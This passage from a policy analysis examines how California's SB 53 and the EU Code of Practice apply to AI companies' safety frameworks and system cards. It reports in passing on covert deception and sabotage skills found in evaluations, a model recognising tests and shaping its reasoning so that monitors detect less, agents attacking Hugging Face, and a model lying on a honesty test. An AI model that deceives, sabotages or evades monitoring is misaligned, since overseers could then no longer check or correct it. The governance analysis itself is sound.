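OpenAI would also have had trouble relying on its oversight. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI concedes in the card that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, though it did say the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. It also found strong sabotage skills, and warned that gains in such skills may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do.

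If the safeguards were required, OpenAI came close to admitting in the system card that it did not have them. Its unpublished internal reports might contain a stronger case.

### Treating a model as High without finding that it is

GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but it never concluded that the model had that capability.

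A lawyer could argue that the framework did not require safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, because it requires them for systems that "reach High capability" and OpenAI had not determined that this model did. The framework also does not provide for treating a model as High as a precaution. It allows the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff that reviews test results, to find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research.

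OpenAI did not use this defence in its public reply, and its other statements would undermine it. According to the card, treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for software developers, links the model's High treatment to a framework that "requires additional safeguards". It would be odd if a precautionary label triggered the safeguards against misuse but not the safeguards against misalignment listed on the next line.

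If the precautionary label triggers every duty, a company has a reason not to apply it to a borderline model. If it triggers none, a company can take credit for caution and then choose which safeguards to adopt. A framework could avoid both problems by stating which duties the label triggers.

Mowshowitz would extend the precaution to autonomy, arguing that OpenAI must treat a model as highly autonomous if it cannot rule that out. On this view, the safeguards were required even under OpenAI's reading of the framework. The principle is sensible, but the framework does not contain it or define a High level of autonomy. Still, OpenAI applied two different standards in one system card, acting on the possibility of dangerous hacking skills but waiting for evidence of long-range autonomy.

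### Who decides what a framework means

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The framework has no similar rule for when it is unclear which safeguards it requires. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve a dispute over the framework's wording before a model ships.

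Gallagher describes similar disputes at other companies. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and said in response to a follow-up question that it had also run additional evaluations.

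If California's Attorney General sued after a release, a court could decide what the framework means. OpenAI's note would be evidence of what the company intended, but it should not settle the matter. SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks so that outsiders can hold them to the text, and outsiders cannot see an unstated intention. OpenAI also published its interpretation alongside the model it exempted. If that were enough, a company could excuse almost any breach by issuing a clarification. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the model.

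A court might still be reluctant to penalise OpenAI over a sentence with two plausible meanings, because courts tend to want a clear rule before they impose a penalty. Courts also often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would count against OpenAI, but a framework is not a contract. It is hard to predict which consideration would matter more.

The note helps OpenAI more with SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements. OpenAI disclosed how it read the framework, how little it could measure autonomy and where its monitoring fell short, so it would be hard to call the card misleading on those points. Those disclosures also gave critics most of their evidence that OpenAI had broken the framework. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI violated SB 53, acknowledges that the company is being punished partly for its honesty.

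### What happened afterwards

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on the case or confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding was publicly known by September. That month, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, wrote only that "some have claimed" the release broke California law.

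OpenAI promised in the system card to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework. By early September, seven months later, it had not revised the framework, according to Not For Private Gain, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would update the framework, but it did so in response to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July and the cyber capabilities of a newer model.

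OpenAI kept a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment in its later system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. This was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, so the disputed rule now mattered for more than a specialised coding tool.

The Hugging Face attack revived the argument. The models involved reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's own condition. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking "where are the safeguards now". The attack makes OpenAI's narrower reading less useful to the company for the models that carried it out. Those models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

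By July, however, OpenAI's framework under SB 53 was the Frontier Governance Framework. Not For Private Gain describes it as weaker than the older document and largely limited to externally deployed models. If that is right, California may no longer be able to enforce the disputed line, which concerns internal deployment, even if a court accepted the Midas Project's reading of it.

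## Changing a framework once the law refers to it

OpenAI could have settled what the disputed line meant for future models by rewriting it, and SB 53 would have allowed either a stricter or a looser version. Section 22757.12(b) of the act requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need a regulator's approval.

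### What the amendment rules require

The legislature defined twelve terms in SB 53, but not "material modification". The ordinary meaning would cover changes that matter to someone relying on the framework, such as a higher capability threshold, but not corrected typos. Clarifications are harder to classify. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI presented its narrower reading as what it had always meant. A company that takes this view can say it has modified nothing and doesn't have to provide a justification, even if many readers thought it had promised a safeguard that it now says was never required.

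A new version can apparently take effect before the public sees it, which also favours the developer. Suppose the company in the biology example finds that its new model has crossed the threshold and that the promised filters need another two months. A competitor is about to release a similar model. The company raises its threshold, releases the model without filters the next day and publishes the new framework four weeks later. SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. The Attorney General could argue that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, since outsiders cannot hold it to any other. The company could answer that the act allows it to modify the framework first and publish it afterwards.

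In either case the company would have to be honest about what it had done, so it could not tell customers that the model met the published framework. If it cited new scientific evidence when its real reason was the competitor, the justification would probably break the ban on misleading statements. But SB 53 sets no standard for a good justification, so the company could give the competitor as its reason.

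New York and Illinois built their laws on the same template, so the yearly review and the 30-day rule should also apply in New York from 1 January 2027 and in Illinois from 1 January 2028. In Illinois, the yearly audit should reveal whether a company changed its framework without publishing the change.

The EU Code goes further, requiring a signatory to assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. The signatory must record how and why it made each update and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The assessment also covers past conduct. OpenAI accordingly promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to draft and carry out a corrective plan if it finds it has not adhered to the Code, but it makes no equivalent promise for California.

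### Can a developer lower its own standard?

California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard for frameworks, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. A company can therefore replace a strict commitment with a lax one as long as the new framework still addresses all ten required topics. The change should not excuse an earlier breach of the old one.

The developer's own amendment procedure may slow it down a little. That procedure is one of the ten topics, so a company that ignores it fails to comply with its framework. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates, and staff must present material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". If managers skipped this step, the Attorney General would have a fairly simple case. But the framework does not expressly give either body a veto, and OpenAI could amend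 the procedure too.

A signatory of the EU Code has less freedom to change its framework. It may raise the level of risk it accepts, but it has to justify the new level to the AI Office, which can object on the grounds that the new framework is weaker. In the three states, officials can mostly object only to how a company made or announced the change.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

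The most disputed revision so far is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did. In version 3.0, Anthropic still promised to delay, but only in certain competitive situations, which it set out in an appendix.

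| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Matching or exceeding those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
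| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model is "highly capable" in this sense if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when it is in a close race and at least one competitor has weak safeguards. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so even the promises it does make may seldom apply.

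Anthropic said it made the change mainly because it might face a close race with careless competitors. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It called this a collective action problem, and said the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said its earlier lists of required controls for future models had proved too rigid.

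Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. It promises to say publicly whether it met the roadmap's goals. The Risk Reports are due every three to six months and cover all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

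The difference between Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry is greatest for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model show that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and externally reviewed Risk Reports, but does not guarantee that it will reach the recommended level of safety.

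Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, cautiously supported the change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It argued that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it will not follow, but said that whether the update does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

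Anthropic is right that a lone pause does little about the risk from everyone else's models. But every leading company can make the same argument. Each may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and if they all act on that belief, none of them pauses.

The timing makes the revision look worse. According to its online log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the policy that attached specific requirements to that threshold. However, Anthropic was already reporting on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, even though it judged that they had not reached the threshold, and the new Risk Reports extend that practice.

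Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. In version 3.2 it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 followed in July.

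### Did Anthropic owe California a justification?

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, but the duty to justify a material modification almost certainly did not apply. That duty covers the developer's "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic had already designated its separate compliance framework for that purpose. Anthropic repeated in a footnote to version 3.0 that it addresses SB 53's requirements elsewhere. The duty would have applied only if a court treated the voluntary policy as a second statutory framework, or if Anthropic had also materially changed the compliance framework to match.

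The result would probably have been the same if the duty had applied, because Anthropic did at least as much as SB 53 requires. It published the new policy by the date the policy took effect, explained why it had dropped the old commitment and kept the earlier versions online.

The EU Code limits the practical effect of the change more than SB 53 does. Anthropic has signed the Code, which commits it not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. It cannot cancel that commitment by editing its Responsible Scaling Policy. It could still argue to the AI Office that a given level of risk is acceptable, and the Office would have to decide how much weight to give other companies' behaviour.

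### OpenAI's competitor clause and its unfinished revision

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework took competitors' conduct into account almost a year earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI must then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

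These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to match the least careful company. But OpenAI itself would judge whether overall risk had increased, and once a dangerous model is widely available, a company can easily argue that a second one adds little risk.

A company that put a clause of this kind in its statutory framework would largely avoid SB 53's amendment rule. The framework would already permit the company to lower its safeguards, so doing so would not be a modification that it had to justify publicly within 30 days. OpenAI has not included the clause in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It could only take competitors into account when judging what level of risk is acceptable.

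If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 until May 2026, replacing it with a narrower text was arguably a material modification. OpenAI said in its announcement that the new document explains how its practices fit emerging legal requirements. That explains why OpenAI wrote the document, but hardly justifies leaving out a particular safeguard. SB 53 does not make clear whether a developer must justify each change or only the revision as a whole.

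OpenAI announced another revision on 18 August 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. It had already adopted many of them, including tighter isolation of its research systems and mandatory monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

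OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework since then. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified a model as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. It described its safeguards more fully on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By then it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also come to believe that frontier models should train without live internet access.

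OpenAI may lawfully do more than its framework requires, and it could not reasonably have waited for a revised framework before securing its systems. But California can enforce these additional practices only if OpenAI writes them into its statutory framework. Until then, the company can drop any of them without publishing a reason, as long as it does not mislead anyone about dropping them.

### The Future of Life Institute's finding

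The *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits. Some had made their pledges depend on competitors, which reviewers described as a "moving goalpost".

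The institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, applying their own weights. The institute averaged these grades and did not disclose the individual ones. Anthropic's safety framework received the highest grade, a B-, but the institute urged the company to reverse the change to its pause commitments.

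The grades are the judgments of a small group of experts, and a different panel could have weighed the evidence differently. The finding on pause pledges depends less on the experts' judgment, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, such as the two versions of Anthropic's policy. But it describes four companies' changes in the same way, and they may not be equally serious. OpenAI's clause, for example, lets it lower safeguards only under stated conditions, while Anthropic gave up a general commitment.

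Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, put the criticism more strongly in the Future of Life Institute's summary, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This is partly fair in Anthropic's case, because its policy allows it to go ahead when the absolute risk from the industry's models is high. Anthropic promises to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risk, but it can publish a report after making the decision.

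The same index credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework, and Meta with describing risks in more detail. Companies were covering more subjects in their frameworks while promising less about when they would stop. SB 53 encourages the broader coverage but does nothing to prevent the weaker promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

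### Flexibility and competition

The case for letting companies amend their frameworks freely is that nobody can write good safety rules for models that don't exist yet. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A law that froze the original deadline would have kept a worse rule in place. Similarly, in 2026 OpenAI had to extend its monitoring quickly after the attack because it had not applied it to all training runs that used tools. Companies would also make fewer commitments if they could not easily withdraw the ones that turned out badly.

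The argument against letting companies revise their frameworks is that a company can remove a legal duty just before it becomes burdensome. In California the duty is whatever the company last wrote, and the pressure to rewrite it is greatest when a competitor is about to release a model and the promised safeguard is not ready. One company's weaker framework then gives the others a reason to weaken theirs. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in an essay of 30 November, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company called for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage, and said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable rules.

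Companies sometimes stop without a legal duty. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is some evidence against the view that competition always prevents companies from stopping voluntarily, though the pause followed serious failures that had already drawn public attention. A company with only an ambiguous test result would find it much easier to continue.

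The argument for flexibility is convincing when a company changes how it tests or which safeguard it uses. It is much weaker when the company decides to accept more risk, because that decision seldom responds to a technical discovery that requires action within days. Lawmakers could treat the two kinds of change differently by requiring public notice before a weaker commitment takes effect. They could also hold any model already being tested to the old version, so that a company could not lower its standard for a model that had just failed to meet it.

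## When a system card also serves as a legal report

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an older one. By contrast, a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the changed version. Large developers generally publish a system card at release anyway, so the legislature let them put the required information there instead of writing a second document.

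### What California requires

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must give its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on using it. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under the framework for that model.

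These summaries can be very short, because SB 53 sets no length for them and does not require scores, test questions or methods. In the biology example, the company could write that it had tested the model for help with pathogens, found that the model crossed the threshold, given one outside laboratory a week with it and added filters. That sentence would probably cover all four summaries for biology, but a researcher could not use it to judge whether the test was any good.

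Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that developers who already disclose the required information in system cards would count as compliant. This is correct as long as the card includes every item the statute requires. A card with 200 pages on safety but no list of supported languages would still be missing a required item. The breach would be trivial but unusually easy to prove, because anyone can compare the card with the statute's list.

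### What the EU requires

Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the EU requires disclosure directly to regulators, while California requires disclosure to the public. The EU's Model Report is much more detailed as a result. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory to describe the model's design, training and expected uses, the principles it should follow, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message). The signatory must also justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead.

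A signatory must also include in the report all test results relevant to the risks, an account of how it ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are a useful safeguard because a company writing a system card can choose which transcripts to print.

The signatory must supply any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or justify not having used any. It also has to outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Smaller companies may give less detail.

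The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version and the Office considers the company is acting in good faith. The interim version must contain the reasons for going ahead and anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape. Neither the EU nor California sets aside time for anyone to read the report before customers start using the model.

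| Information | Who receives it | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | The public | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break the law |
| Unredacted text of that report | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | Does not apply |
| California summaries of risk from internal use | OES | The redaction rule covers only published documents |
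| Full EU Model Report | The AI Office | Only what national security laws require |
| Detailed EU records of tests and safeguards | The AI Office, on request; the developer keeps them for at least 10 years | The Code states no exception |
| Summary of the EU Model Report | The public, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

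When a signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report, the summary must describe its risk assessment results and safeguards in general terms. The signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model meeting the Code's criteria. In principle, one public document could serve both regimes, since the Code lets a company deliver its Model Report through a public link. But the company would then be publishing its security measures and development plans, which it has good reasons to keep private.

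California's redaction rule matters less for a transparency report than for a framework. A company that redacts part of a published test result must explain the redaction, but it can leave the test out of its summary without explanation, because an omission isn't a redaction. The rule therefore slightly favours companies that write less.

### GPT-6 Astra's card, item by item

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

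The table compares the card with SB 53's list. "Unclear" means OpenAI does not state the item in the opening sections on the release, the training data and internal deployment, where a reader would expect it. The company may state it later in the card or elsewhere on its website.

| Legal item | What OpenAI provides | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | The card is on OpenAI's own site | Met |
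| Way to contact the developer | No contact route in the opening sections | Unclear |
| Release date | 3 September 2026 | Met |
| Supported languages | No list in the opening sections | Unclear |
| Kinds of output | Tests with image inputs, but no list of outputs in the opening sections | Unclear |
| Intended uses | Tests in coding, browsing and office software, but no general statement in the opening sections | Partly met |
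| General restrictions on use | Limits on dangerous requests, with stricter rules for users under 18, but no full terms of use in the opening sections | Partly met |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Met |
| Results | High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cybersecurity, below High for self-improvement | Met |
| Role of outside evaluators | Work by the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Gray Swan, among others | Met |
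| Other steps under the framework | Encryption of model checkpoints, monitoring, and alignment tests before internal use | Met |

OpenAI is least clear on the easy items, though it does far more than the law requires on the difficult ones. Anthropic handles the easy items more simply. Its Transparency Hub has a summary table for Claude Opus 4.7 that gives the release date, the modalities and the services where customers can use the model, and links to the usage policy.

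A table like this is helpful, but publishing it separately from the card raises a small legal question. SB 53 requires "a transparency report containing all" of the items, so a company that spreads them over several web pages depends on a court treating those pages as one report. A court would probably do so if the pages were linked and easy to find. A company could avoid the question by putting the table on the card's first page.

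SB 53 requires developers to disclose only the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. OpenAI could have met this requirement by naming the evaluators and giving the number of days they had, but it also reports what they found and how some of their testing was limited. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days, and on two of those days it had high-volume access and could read the model's reasoning. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. The AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well Astra's behaviour can be monitored when it works as an agent.

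### Which framework the card refers to

A large developer has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its statutory framework. In May, OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its statutory framework, but it cites the Preparedness Framework in the Astra card's overview and in the introduction to the card's chapter on severe risks.

This is probably harmless for biology. The middle tier in the newer framework and the High level in the older one both concern giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, so the same tests can serve both. But a reader checking OpenAI's compliance has to match the two documents first. Anthropic makes this easier in its card for *Claude Fable 5*, which says it tested risks outlined in both its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework.

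The Astra card's wording still reflects the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI writes that its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for internal deployment "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". Mentioning both conditions is consistent with the position OpenAI defended in February, that High cyber capability alone does not trigger the requirement for misalignment safeguards. It is not strong evidence for that position, because Astra is at the Critical level and the dispute concerned a model at High.

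Companies can also use a card to describe changes to a framework. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic described its new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons as a clarification in that model's card, but as a revision in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model met the earlier threshold if it could significantly help people trying to make such weapons. It meets the new one if it can replace scarce, world-class human expertise, which he considers strictly harder to reach.

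He is right about the label if the new threshold excludes forms of help that the old one covered. SB 53's duty to justify changes probably didn't apply to this voluntary policy, and Anthropic had disclosed the revision in the policy itself. But anyone who read only the card could have concluded that the standard hadn't changed.

### Conclusions that rest on judgement

Astra's High rating for biology depends on several choices by OpenAI, not just on test scores. The company used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance.

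| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two thresholds on its raw scores and three after OpenAI counted refusals as successes. That adjustment is sensible, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. But OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests Astra passed, since models may now score too high for the tests to be informative. The company gives no rule for how many passes make a model High. It says Astra should "precautionarily" be treated as High and that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

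Elsewhere in the same chapter, OpenAI writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology. The difference between reaching a level and being treated as if it had been reached was one of the issues left unresolved in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. The distinction matters less here because OpenAI says it will keep the High safeguards either way.

OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology depends even more on where it put the thresholds. In one test, the model had to predict how well variants of a virus's protein shell would package. Astra scored 0.528 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The threshold was 0.600, a preliminary figure based on advice from experts inside and outside the company. Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.500. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so there is no sign of a sudden improvement. For a second test, on how mutations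 change a human protein, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that this was difficult. Astra scored 0.40 on that test.

The most consequential judgement in the card is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though it is harder to monitor. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning Astra writes before it acts. Astra is also much better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in that reasoning. OpenAI released it mainly because it respected security and safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's alignment tests. OpenAI promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that models are aligned, but does not specify the limit in that passage.

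The decision may well have been reasonable, and OpenAI disclosed the evidence against it. California's Attorney General would still find the decision hard to challenge, because OpenAI had not published a figure that it could violate. The AI Office could ask what would undermine OpenAI's justification. OpenAI partly answers this in the card by warning that similar declines in future models would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting misbehaviour.

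Companies also justify a new model by comparing it with an old one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic argues that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing "very low" alignment risk. In the summary of the Fable 5 card a month earlier, Anthropic had put the overall alignment risk at "low". The comparison saves work, but any weakness in the first assessment carries over to the second. The Code permits similar reasoning if the signatory justifies in its Model Report why the older model is a safe reference and why the new one is at least as safe.

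### Releases to selected customers

Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave Astra first to customers in its Daybreak programme, with broad availability to follow. OpenAI published the system card the same day, so it did not need to decide whether this first step was a deployment, but a company that wanted to delay its report would have to.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access that a developer gives primarily to develop or evaluate the model. Whether access counts as deployment therefore depends on its purpose, regardless of how many customers receive the model. Apollo had Astra for three days to evaluate it, which was not a deployment, but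 the Daybreak customers' access was one if they received the model mainly for their own work.

Claude Mythos 5 is a clearer case of a lasting limited release. Anthropic offers this version, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. These partners are third parties using the model, so SB 53 should require a report even though the model is not available to the public. Anthropic covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in one system card.

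The exception for evaluation could still cause problems. Suppose a company gives an unreleased model to 50 businesses, lets them use it in their daily work and asks for monthly feedback. The company could call this an evaluation programme, but the businesses would mostly be using the model rather than evaluating it. The Attorney General could look at whether the businesses paid, what they did with the model and whether the company had a real test plan. The EU would instead consider whether the company had placed the model on the market, and supplying it to a few paying customers would probably qualify.

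When the company later opens the model to everyone, SB 53 does not clearly require another report, because the model is no longer new and wider access alone does not modify it. Yet the risk may be much greater with millions of users than with 50 vetted businesses. A company that publishes only the required summaries at the first stage could therefore finish its reporting before the riskier stage begins.

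### Late and missing cards

Before SB 53, companies sometimes cited how they had classified a release to explain why it lacked a model card or system card. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later, in April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July.

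No law required these cards at the time, though Google, OpenAI and xAI had voluntarily promised openness in Seoul. Under SB 53, Google's explanation would fail for a frontier model, because people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro for their own purposes, whatever Google called the release. OpenAI's explanation would depend on how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4.1, which outsiders often cannot check.

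Since the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to publish detailed cards for their major models, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. Both companies usually published cards before the law required it, so this doesn't show that the law made them punctual. In the law's first weeks, the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Deep Think concerned whether the companies had followed their frameworks, not whether their cards were late.

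### When a changed model needs a new report

The Deep Think case shows why the definition of "substantially modified" matters. Google said its evaluations of the older model still applied, despite a large jump in one reasoning score. SB 53 sets no numerical threshold and leaves the definition to each large developer's framework, so a company could count only retraining, or it could count any large increase in dangerous capabilities. Counting capability increases suits the law's purpose better, because what users and attackers can do with a model depends on its capabilities, however the company achieved them.

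Changes to safeguards are harder to classify. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A company that removed such safeguards after release would make the model more dangerous without necessarily altering the model itself, and could argue that SB 53 requires no new report. The EU Code leaves less room for this argument, because Samwald and colleagues count differences in safeguards as differences between versions, which a signatory must describe in the Model Report.

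On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model and that OpenAI described as built on existing capabilities. California probably doesn't require a new transparency report for an unmodified model in a new product, so this appendix may have been voluntary. A week earlier, OpenAI had added another appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. SB 53 allows a report to be part of a larger document, so it can be an appendix. But if those models are frontier models, OpenAI must provide every required item for each of them by the day it deploys them.

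The Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power for running the model, and new ways of building it into products. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market.

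### Corrections and updates between releases

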